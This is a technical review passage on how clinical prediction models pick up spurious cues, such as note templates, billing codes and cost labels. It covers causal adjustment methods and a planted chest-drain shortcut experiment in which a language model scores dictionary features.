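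Some templates add text to notes based on billing data. *Reducing Preventive-to-E/M Code Conversion Using a Diagnosis-Triggered Documentation Template* describes a family medicine clinic whose template adds a passage on preventive care when the diagnoses for the current visit include "annual physical examination". A language model reading these notes could use the passage as a stand-in for the diagnosis. People who come for a checkup are probably healthier than people who come with a complaint, so the passage would predict good outcomes at this clinic, but it would be absent at clinics without the rule.

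Templates also affect which facts get recorded. *Adherence to Evidence-Based Guidelines and Implications When Designing Electronic Documentation for Urinary Catheters* compares a hospital that had an electronic template for catheters with one that did not. Staff at the hospital with the template recorded who had inserted the catheter in 44% of cases, compared with 12% at the other hospital.

To see how much a model could gain from such a difference, suppose a developer pools equal numbers of notes from two hospitals where 10% and 2% of patients die, and only the first hospital's template has a certain header. The header then appears in 83% of the notes on patients who died and 48% of the notes on survivors. By the single-cue formula from the pneumonia example, the header gives an AUROC of 0.68, even though it can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital. A field that staff fill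 in 44% of the time at the first hospital and 12% at the second would give only 0.56. Fixed boilerplate is therefore the stronger cue, and Mu and Chen list such boilerplate among the artifacts they try to suppress in their mortality model.

Adjusting statistically for a note's hospital of origin would deal with the header, but not with differences within one hospital. In the intensive care notes, the mix of copied, templated and typed text depended on the author's seniority and on how many notes the author had to write that day. The copied share of residents' notes also rose from 42% to 56% in five years. Hospitals can also change their notes abruptly. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* reports that new templates on three campuses shortened notes by 40% on average. A model trained on the older notes would then receive different text from the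 same hospital, even if the patients had not changed.

Copying also preserves statements that are no longer true. Grattan and colleagues had one reviewer check the copied text in 173 residents' notes, and 149 of them (86%) contained at least one error. In one note, a sentence copied from two days earlier stated that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day. A model could interpret that sentence correctly and use it in a medically sound way, but still be wrong about the patient.

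### Diagnosis codes and payment

Hospitals describe each stay with International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, largely to get paid. Billing data can mislead a model in three ways. The model can use a hospital's coding habits as a cue, a code entered after the outcome can reveal that outcome, or billing data can serve as the label the model learns to predict.

Coding habits differ widely between hospitals. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance caused by inaccurate coding in administrative health data* compared German hospitals' codes with patients' charts. The share of patients with severe sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) who had received the matching code ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another. When hospitals did use the code, it was right in most cases, and how often it was right did not differ significantly between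 them. But a missing code means different things at different hospitals. If one patient in ten had severe sepsis at both of these hospitals, about 9% of the patients without the code would have it at the first and about 4.5% at the second. A model trained at the second hospital would therefore underestimate the risk of severe sepsis in patients without the code at the first.

Payment changes these habits. In *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015) tracked how well codes for organ failure matched clinical signs, such as days on a ventilator, between 2005 and 2013. In a letter responding to the study, *Impact of documentation on interpretation of administrative data*, Antonios (2016) notes that hospitals were coding a growing share of these organ failures. He attributes this to documentation programs whose main aim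 was financial. In earlier studies he cites, such programs raised the expected death rate without changing the observed one, so patients looked sicker only on paper. A risk model that takes codes as inputs would also overestimate how sick these patients were.

A code can depend on which treatment a patient received. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin and crystalloids, two fluids used in sepsis. Because albumin costs more, patients who receive it are more likely to get a sepsis code, while only the most severe cases among patients on crystalloids get one. Anyone who selects patients by this code would therefore overestimate how well albumin works.

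These cues would be hard to recognize in a list of a model's features. "Acute kidney failure" is a medical concept, and a reviewer who didn't know that the hospital had started a coding program would have no reason to reject it.

### Codes entered after the outcome

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, tested how well a model can predict death during a hospital stay when it receives the diagnostic codes for that same stay. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, where staff finalize the codes after discharge. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, reached an AUROC of 0.976 from the codes alone, higher than published models that also used many other data from the same records.

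The largest weights explain the score. A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. These codes record that the patient was dying or had died, so they would not exist yet when a doctor needed the prediction, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Many studies predict something about a hospital stay from that stay's own diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed the 100 prediction studies with the most citations per year that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 (40.2%) used its diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against this. The review doesn't measure how much the codes inflated each study's results, and its findings can't be extended to hospitals' private data.

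External validation is unlikely to catch this error. Other hospitals also finalize their codes after discharge, so the model would do well on archived records from almost anywhere and fail only in live use. Inspecting the model works better, since anyone who knows when coders enter "brain death" should be alarmed to see it at the top of a list. Other entries are harder to interpret. A superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in one of the models, and the researchers could only guess that doctors bother to record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

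*Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* recommends fixing the problem by keeping only diagnoses flagged as present on admission and removing codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Ramadan and colleagues object that coders assign this flag after the codes themselves, so it does not show what anyone knew at admission either. They advise developers to go by when each entry was stored in the record.

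### Billing data as the label

If a label comes from billing data, a model can predict it correctly and still be wrong about the patient. The number of sepsis cases, for example, depends on which codes are counted. Fleischmann, Thomas-Rueddel and colleagues (2016), in an abstract for the *36th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, counted severe sepsis in German hospitals from 2007 to 2013 in two ways. They found 941,957 patients when they required an explicit sepsis code, and 4,785,511 when they accepted any infection code together with an organ failure code. A model trained on either definition would partly learn hospitals' coding habits along with which patients have sepsis.

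In the best-documented case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's medical costs in the following year. Hospitals used this prediction to judge who needed care.

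The researchers had the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. They checked whether a given score R meant the same thing for both groups, first for health H, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, and then for cost C:

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White], but E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

The algorithm predicted cost, as its developers had trained it to do, and at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the cutoff above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The paper suggests several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health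 system. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
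|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable by the usual measures, yet the proportion of Black patients almost doubles from the first to the last. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84%.

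Looking for a suspicious feature would probably not have revealed this. The inputs were earlier diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, all sensible predictors of future cost. The result could be biased without any spurious input, and removing an input would not have changed what the model was trained to predict. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores, separately for each group, with health measures that were not part of the label, such as blood pressure and blood sugar. They could do so only because they had both the algorithm's scores and the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

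### Pneumonia and asthma

In one well-known case, reading a model's learned terms revealed a dangerous pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the case to a US research project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

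One of the less accurate methods produced readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying. The link was present in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma. But a tool that used this rule to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

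The neural networks had presumably learned the same asthma pattern, and the researchers could have corrected them for it. They rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also receive especially aggressive care and so appear to be at lower risk than they are. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that someone could change.

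Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up separate terms, one for each input and a few for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is death, β₀ sets the average risk, and g converts a probability into log odds, a scale on which the terms can be added. Each fⱼ is a curve on which a doctor can see how the risk changes with a variable such as age. On 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died, the model reached an AUROC of 0.858. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and random forests, a standard method that is hard to interpret, reached 0.846.

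Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the cause, but say this needs further investigation. The curves also reflected how staff recorded data. Predicted risk was lower when a common kidney test had the value zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients for the same reason.

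A reader needed to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous to see that the model's asthma term had the wrong direction. To explain the term, the reader also needed to know that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which was not among the model's 46 inputs. Whether the term was a problem also depended on what the model was for. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually get.

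The term's name would not have raised suspicion, since asthma is obviously relevant to pneumonia. An auditor who only sorted features into medical concepts and artifacts would keep it. To catch the problem, the auditor also needs to see whether the feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, and to recognize that the direction is surprising.

The researchers still had to decide how to correct the asthma term. They could set it to zero, but the model would still understate the risk of an asthmatic who stays at home. They could also change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but they could not tell from the data by how much. Measuring that would mean withholding treatment from asthmatics with pneumonia, which, as Caruana (2017) notes in another talk, would be unethical.

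## What causal inference says about confounding and learned features

In the pneumonia data, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Whether a cue affects the outcome in the world is a separate question from whether it affects the model's output. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen if someone changed one thing, requires different evidence for each question.

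Feature ablation measures only the cue's effect on the model. If the edit removes the cue and nothing else, no confounder among the patients can distort the result, because the model is compared with and without the edit on the same input. For the same reason, the result does not show why the cue accompanies the outcome, which depends on how hospitals and patients produced the data.

### A template at two hospitals

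In an invented example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 notes. Hospital A uses a certain template in 90% of its notes, and hospital B uses it in 10%. The death rate is 10% at A and 2% at B, and within each hospital it is the same with or without the template.

| | Deaths with the template | Deaths without the template |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Hospital B | 2 of 100 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
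| Both | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

In the pooled notes, patients with the template die more often by 6.4 percentage points. A causal graph shows why, with arrows that run from cause to effect:

template ← hospital → death

A path runs from the template back to the hospital and from there to death, though no arrow leads from the template to death. A path that begins with an arrow pointing into the cue, here the template, is called a back-door path. It makes the template and death correlated even though neither affects the other. Comparing notes within one hospital closes the path.

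The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out which variables are sufficient for this. As Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, state his back-door criterion, none of the variables may be an effect of the cue, and together they must block every path between cue and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the cue. In the example, the hospital meets both conditions, so the adjustment formula applies:

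P(death | do(template)) = Σ P(death | template, h) × P(h)

The sum runs over the hospitals h, and "do" means that someone imposes the template instead of merely observing it. The ordinary death rate among notes with the template has almost the same form. *CISepsis*, a paper on detecting sepsis early, writes out this unadjusted version, which differs only in its weights:

P(death | template) = Σ P(death | template, h) × P(h | template)

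Hospital A supplies 90% of the notes with the template, so their unadjusted rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. The adjusted rate weights each hospital by its share of all notes, which is one half, so it is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. The adjusted rate for notes without the template is also 6%, so adjustment removes the gap.

*Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) gives the standard formula for the size of such a distortion. If a linear model leaves out a confounder, the weight on the cue is off by β₂ × δ₁, where β₂ is the confounder's effect on the outcome and δ₁ is how much more common the confounder is when the cue is present. In the hospital example, being at hospital A raises mortality by 8 percentage points, and notes with the template are 80 percentage points more likely to come from A than notes without it. The weight on the template is therefore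 off by 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points, which is the whole gap.

A model whose only input is the template would learn to predict a 9.2% risk of death with it and 2.8% without it. Ablating its template feature would lower the prediction by 6.4 points, although the template has no effect on patients. If a third hospital always used the template and 2% of its patients died, the model would predict 9.2% for everyone there. An adjusted model would predict 6%, still three times the actual rate. Adjustment stops the template from influencing the prediction, but estimating the new hospital's death rate requires data from that hospital.

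### When the template marks a high-risk ward

Now suppose each hospital uses the template only in its high-risk ward. At both hospitals, 9.2% of patients in that ward die, compared with 2.8% of other patients. The ward has 900 patients at A and 100 at B, so overall mortality is about 8.6% at A and 3.4% at B. The pooled death rates with and without the template are the same as before.

This time, adjusting for the hospital doesn't change the gap, because it is 6.4 points within each hospital. If a developer removes the template feature and the notes don't reveal the ward in some other way, the model loses its only information about which patients are at higher risk. It then has to predict 6% for everyone, which is 3.2 points too low for patients in the ward and 3.2 points too high for the rest.

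The template still doesn't cause deaths. The ward influences both the template and the risk of death, so it is also a confounder, and a study of whether the template harms patients would adjust for the ward and find no effect. But a model built to predict deaths should use the association that the ward creates between the template and death. Most medical evidence is also predictive without being causal. For example, a shadow on an X-ray helps diagnose pneumonia but doesn't cause it. A rule that removed every cue without a causal effect on the outcome would therefore remove nearly everything a diagnostic model needs.

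Even real information from one hospital may not apply at another. The third hospital uses the template everywhere, so the template doesn't show which ward a patient is in, and the prediction of 9.2% is as wrong as before.

The example also shows why nobody can tell from activations alone whether a cue is spurious. Suppose nothing else in the notes reveals the hospital or the ward. Then, apart from chance, both versions of the example give a developer the same notes with the same outcomes, so training produces the same model, with the same activations, dictionary and ablation results. Yet the template merely identifies a hospital in one version and identifies patients at high risk in the other. No analysis of the model can distinguish the two versions, but a developer can distinguish them using a data column that records the hospital.

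### Adjusting a text classifier

Landeiro and Culotta (2016) based a method for training text classifiers on the adjustment formula. During training, the classifier receives the confounder as an extra input alongside the words of the text. To classify a new text whose confounder is unknown, it computes a prediction for each possible value of the confounder and averages the predictions, weighting each by how common that value was in the training data.

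Adding the confounder as an input leads the classifier to put less weight on words that merely indicate it, because training penalizes large weights. In one experiment, researchers predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. In training data where 90% of the New Yorkers were men, an ordinary classifier gave some weight to words such as "makeup" and "bestie". With gender added as an input, these weights were close to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight.

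A strong form of the adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary classifier when the link between gender and city differed greatly between training and test data, and at most about 2 points less accurate when the link stayed the same.

The researchers had created those differences by choosing which users to include. In their 2018 paper, they also looked for shifts that arise without such selection. They trained classifiers on tweets from late 2013 to predict the party of members of the US Congress, with the topic (healthcare or not) as the confounder, and tested them on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between topic and party changed by up to 0.4. When the change was largest, the ordinary classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, had fallen from 0.785 to 0.64, and the adjusted classifier scored about 8 points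 higher. But with two confounders, the researchers also found cases of "over-adjustment", in which controlling for a variable reduced accuracy. The ward example shows one way this can happen.

Researchers call the problem confounding by provenance when the source of a clinical note affects both its wording and how common the outcome is. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applied backdoor adjustment to detecting substance abuse in 4,405 notes from two institutions. The paper reports that the adjustment can reduce the harm caused when the relation between institution and outcome shifts. Any such method can also reduce accuracy somewhat where the old correlation persists or grows stronger, because the classifier ignores a cue that is still predictive.

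All of these studies had the confounder on record for every training text. The adjustment can't start without that column.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it would mean for a model to ignore a cue completely. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, such as a hospital's documentation style, and let X(z) be the note that staff would have written about the same patient if the style had been z. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the model's prediction, f, is the same whichever style the staff used:

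f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

This is close to the definition of zero reliance, except that the change happens in the world that produces the note. Nobody observes both notes for one patient, though for some cues researchers can create the missing version by editing the text. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data, and which condition applies depends on what causes what.

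If the label causes the input, as pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, predictions must not depend on Z among inputs with the same true label. If Z is the hospital, for example, patients with pneumonia must get the same distribution of scores at every hospital, and so must patients without it. In other tasks the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. If a confounder links Z to the label in such a task, predictions must not depend on Z at all.

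The two conditions usually conflict. Suppose an alarm goes off for 80% of the patients who will die and 10% of those who will survive, at both hospitals A and B. This alarm meets the condition for labels that cause the input. But because more patients die at A (10% against 2%), it goes off for 17% of patients at A and 11.4% at B, which violates the other condition's requirement that these rates be equal. Forcing them to be equal would make a good alarm worse.

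Veitch and colleagues enforce a condition by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model violates the condition. They tested this on Amazon clothing reviews by marking the words "the" and "a" in a way that correlated with the review's score. Reviewers write the text to explain their score, so the label causes the input. With the penalty that matches this causal direction, switching the marking in test reviews changed only 1.4% of the predicted labels. The mismatched penalty reduced this to 2.8% at best, and only by making the model much less accurate. In a second task on the same reviews, where the nuisance was the reviewer's sentiment, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

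So the user must name Z in advance, measure it or a stand-in for it, and know the causal direction. Predicting death from a note doesn't fit either direction neatly, because the patient's condition leads to both the text and the death. Satisfying the right condition also doesn't guarantee invariance for each patient. A perfectly invariant predictor ignores everything that Z influences, even if some of it would be useful in every setting. Veitch and colleagues don't offer a test of whether an association is spurious, and call this "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst".

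### Learning across environments

In another family of methods, the developer divides the training data into environments, such as hospitals or years, and the method favors cues that predict the outcome in the same way in all of them. The best-known example, invariant risk minimization (IRM), seeks a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

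Suppose the records in the template example give the year but not the hospital, and in the following year both hospitals use the template in half of their notes. If the template only identifies a hospital, the gap in mortality falls from 6.4 points to zero, and the method can discard the template as unstable. If the template marks the high-risk ward, the gap stays at 6.4 points and the method keeps the template. The developer does not have to suspect the template beforehand. But if the hospitals had not changed how they used the template, the two years would have looked alike and the method could not have distinguished these cases. The method would also keep the chest drain as a cue for pneumothorax, for the same reason that tests at other hospitals can miss that shortcut.

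Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested how well such methods handle confounding by provenance. They describe a model as using the source in two steps. In the template example, the model would first infer the hospital from the text and then apply that hospital's death rate. The model can still infer the hospital correctly when the rate changes, for example because the hospital starts to screen all patients instead of only suspected cases.

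In the training data, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data this ratio was reversed. The study compared ordinary training with 17 alternatives on three datasets: clinical notes mentioning drug abuse, notes used to predict death, and online hate speech. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of six methods on the reversed test data.

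| Training method | Drug abuse in notes | Death | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Repeat examples from rare groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Discard examples from common groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| LISA (blends selected training examples) | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GroupDRO (focuses on the worst group) | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

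Balancing the training data, so that the label was equally common in both sources, did best on average. However, it can mean discarding most of the data. In the template example, hospital B has only 20 deaths, so equalizing the number of deaths and survivors at both hospitals would leave 80 of the 2,000 notes. For predicting death, even the balanced models got fewer than half of the cases right in the worst group.

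Performance on data like the training data did not predict performance after the shift, and no choice of stopping point during training solved the problem. Performance fell steadily as the shift grew. Tan and colleagues therefore advise developers to resample their test data with several strengths of correlation before deployment, which again requires knowing the source of every note. Their experiments covered two sources at a time and one direction of shift. They call the problem mathematically intractable if the confounder is unrecorded and nothing in the data can serve as a proxy for it.

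### Negative controls and sensitivity analysis

Negative controls, an older tool from epidemiology, help when researchers suspect a confounder they haven't measured. A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect, so any effect must come from bias. Suppose a researcher has adjusted for the hospital and still finds higher mortality among patients with the template. The researcher can check whether these patients also had more hospital stays in the previous year, which the template can't have caused. If they did, they were probably sicker to begin with, which points to a confounder like the high-risk ward.

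A researcher can replace the cue in the same way. A software version number at the bottom of a note has no medical meaning, but it varies between hospitals. If it predicts death about as well as the template does, the hospital is a likely explanation for both. The control must share the suspected bias and have no link of its own to the outcome or the cue. A control that shows no association is reassuring only if the unmeasured factor would have affected it. The test in which models still detected lung disease on X-rays with the lungs blacked out uses the same logic.

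Negative controls can also test the detection methods themselves. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines methods that look for information about a patient attribute in a model's activations beyond what the diagnosis explains. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of its detectors flagged one every time. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, between 6 and 8 of 13 detectors flagged patient sex, depending on the model. Excluding the three that failed the control, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did. The user must name the attribute in advance, and most of these detectors measure only whether the model encodes it.

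Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away. The formula β₂ × δ₁ gives a simple version. If a gap of 6.4 points remains within each hospital, an unmeasured factor that is 80 points more common with the template would have to raise mortality by 8 points to account for it. A factor only 20 points more common would have to raise mortality by 32 points, and few things in a hospital have an effect that large. The analysis needs no data on the confounder, but someone has to judge which strengths are plausible. It also can't show whether a strong factor, if there is one, is a billing habit or a high-risk ward.

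### Can dictionary features supply the missing confounders?

Most of these methods require a variable that the dataset may not include. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features without labels, so it might recover the missing variable from the text.

Epidemiologists already do something similar when they estimate treatment effects. *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records* searches the notes of cancer patients for confounders that experts and billing codes may miss. For example, surgeons tend to operate on younger or healthier patients, and a note may describe a patient's condition better than the codes do. *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment* cites a growing literature in which adding many automatically selected variables often controlled confounding better than the researchers'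 own choices.

Those studies start with a treatment and adjust only for information from before it, because adjusting for a consequence of the treatment would hide part of the treatment's effect. Dictionary features aren't labeled as coming before or after treatment. For example, a feature active on "palliative care" might describe the patient's state on arrival or the result of a failed treatment.

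*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of label-free discovery. The researchers tried to remove traces of each document's language or source, without using labels for either, from document embeddings, which summarize a whole text as one list of numbers. One method clusters the embeddings and removes whatever distinguishes the clusters. Another trains a sparse autoencoder, picks the 32 features most closely tied to those clusters, and removes their directions from the embeddings.

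On a Swiss collection in German, French and Italian, the clusters matched the languages so closely that removing them worked as well as using the true labels. After either method, a linear probe identified the language with an AUROC of only 0.577. On documents about US Supreme Court cases from three publishers, clustering left more information about the source (an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.615 using the true labels). The autoencoder made document search and comparison more accurate on average, but so did the simpler methods, and more complex methods were not necessarily better.

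Kiepura and colleagues treat the selected features only as candidates, and they chose collections in which language or source was known to be a nuisance. In hospital notes, the most prominent clusters might be wards or diseases, and the same procedure would then remove medical information. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removes a known source from embeddings and points out that, even when this works, any unobserved confounder remains and its bias could grow or shrink as a result.

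Even a feature that tracks the hospital would measure it imperfectly. If it identifies the hospital correctly in 90% of notes, with errors unrelated to the template, adjusting for it in the first template example leaves 3.9 points of the original 6.4-point gap. At 99% accuracy, 0.7 points remain. In their 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta tested the effect of such errors by deliberately mislabeling the gender of Twitter users. Adjustment with correct labels raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82, but much of this gain disappeared as the errors increased. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), they found that the standard adjustment was ineffective when the confounder was itself predicted by a model.

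Computing the feature from the note itself also creates a problem. The adjustment formula requires the outcome for similar notes at each value of the confounder. If the only sign of the hospital is the template, the feature is active exactly when the template is present, so the data contain no notes with the template and an inactive feature. Adjusting for the feature is then the same as adjusting for the template, whose effect we are trying to estimate.

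Researchers can also mislabel features. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained to predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart. With equal shares of men and women in each group, the AUROC for identifying White patients was 0.57. The researchers then chose training patients so that race was increasingly tied to age or sex. As the tie approached 100%, the AUROC for predicting race approached 0.85 when race was tied to age and 0.84 when it was tied to sex, matching how well the models could predict age and sex. If a feature separates the groups in such data, a researcher could easily label it "race" even though it responds to signs of age.

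Even with accurate features and correct names, someone has to decide which features are spurious. Wang (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tries to automate this for words, such as "Spielberg", which is correlated with positive film reviews. The method estimates how much each word affects the label, then trains a second classifier to sort words into spurious and genuine. A person still has to supply labeled examples, though only a few.

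A dictionary feature that is active on a template can still be a useful lead, because it gives an auditor a reason to ask which hospitals and wards use the template and to obtain the hospital and ward columns. In the example, comparing death rates within each hospital and ward is then enough to show what the template is a proxy for.

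## Experiments with a known shortcut

On a real hospital dataset, an auditor who finds one shortcut can't tell how many others the search missed. To avoid this problem, experimenters choose a shortcut themselves and arrange the training data so that a model will probably learn it. They can then check whether a method finds the shortcut, and whether removing it helps on cases where the cue doesn't match the label. Studies of dictionary features mostly report only the improvement after removal, and several give the method information about the shortcut in advance.

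### Chest drains as a planted shortcut

The chest drain experiment by Fel and colleagues is the closest test of the audit described earlier. They took 1,152 training images, each from a different patient, from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The validation and test sets had 100 patients each, 25 for each combination of disease and drain.

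RAD-DINO, a network already trained on chest X-rays, turned each image into 768 numbers. The researchers kept this network frozen and trained only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers.

An invented example with two directions shows why such a classifier would rely mainly on the drain. Suppose the two groups of X-rays differ by 3 units along a drain direction and by 1 unit along a lung-edge direction. Measured from the midpoint, the average image with pneumothorax lies at (1.5, 0.5) and the average image without it at (−1.5, −0.5). Training tends toward small weights, and the smallest weights that give these two points scores of 1 and −1 are 0.6 for the drain and 0.2 for the lung edge. An untreated patient with a collapsed lung has no drain, so their X-ray lies at (−1.5, 0.5). It scores 0.6 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.8, and the classifier misses the collapsed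 lung. Weights of 0 and 2 would fit the training images equally well and give this X-ray a score of 1, but the training labels don't favor those weights.

To find the shortcut, Fel and colleagues had a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) describe and score the 120 dictionary features most closely linked to the diagnosis. For each feature, the model received the five training X-rays that activated the feature most, with the active areas highlighted. It received no drain labels and no information about how the feature was related to the diagnosis.

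The researchers ran this step with two different prompts. In the tube prompt, they explained the drain shortcut and asked how specifically a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the general prompt, they asked for any cue that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax, without mentioning drains. They kept only features that scored at least 8 out of 10, which left 24 for the tube prompt and 38 for the general one, with 18 in common. Both sets included features for drains crossing the lung. The general set also included features for electrocardiogram leads near the shoulders, text burned into the top border, and the black strip at the bottom edge of some images.

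### From scores to a repaired classifier

Fel and colleagues then turned the selected features into a direction that the classifier could learn to ignore. They took 600 X-rays from outside the validation and test sets, half of them with pneumothorax, and scored each by the average standardized strength of the selected features. Among the 300 with pneumothorax, they paired the 120 highest-scoring images with the 120 lowest-scoring ones, and they did the same for the 300 without it. The direction v is the average difference across these 240 pairs, scaled to length one. Because both images in a pair have the same diagnosis, the difference should contain little of the disease.

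They then trained the classifier again with an added penalty. For a linear classifier with weights w, the simplest version minimizes

classification loss + λ(w · v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, v is (1, 0), so the weights (0.6, 0.2) cost an extra 0.36λ and the weights (0, 2) cost nothing extra. With a large enough λ, training therefore settles on the lung edge. The activations still encode the drain, but the classifier no longer relies on it.

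One direction may not be enough, because drains enter from either side and run at different angles. The researchers therefore added the directions along which the paired images differed most, and eight directions worked better than one.

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training the same classifier on data balanced by disease and drain gave 56.0%. With the directions from either prompt, several versions of the penalty, including the simple one above, matched or exceeded the balanced classifier. Penalties based on a direction computed from drain labels closed most of the gap between ordinary and balanced training, as did older methods that delete such a direction from the activations.

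The study also gives a rough measure of how well the search worked. The direction that separates X-rays with and without a drain label lay almost entirely within the eight directions from either prompt. Its projection onto them had a length of 0.98, where 1 would mean complete overlap. Eight random directions out of 768 would give about 0.10, but this is a weak baseline because the same 600 images produced both the drain direction and the eight directions, and directions along which X-rays vary a lot would overlap more than random ones.

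### How far the drain result goes

The test had only 25 patients in a group, so at an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points. Fel and colleagues averaged three training runs but tested them all on the same patients, so averaging doesn't remove this uncertainty. If the results for ordinary and balanced training were independent, the 22.7-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 14 points. Testing both classifiers on the same patients probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of a few points over the balanced classifier could still easily be due to chance.

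The balanced classifier is also a weak baseline, since its worst-group accuracy of 56% is close to guessing. This may be partly because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four noisy figures. In a test this small, a classifier that is right 65% of the time in every group would have a worst-group accuracy of about 55% on average.

Although the language model's scoring was blind, the experiment still depended on drain labels. Fel and colleagues chose every setting, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on validation patients with drain labels. They also used drain labels to balance the 600 images so that half of the patients with pneumothorax had no drain. The confounded training data had no such patients, so comparing images with the same diagnosis could not have isolated the drain. A developer who had 600 images balanced in this way could train the classifier on them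 instead.

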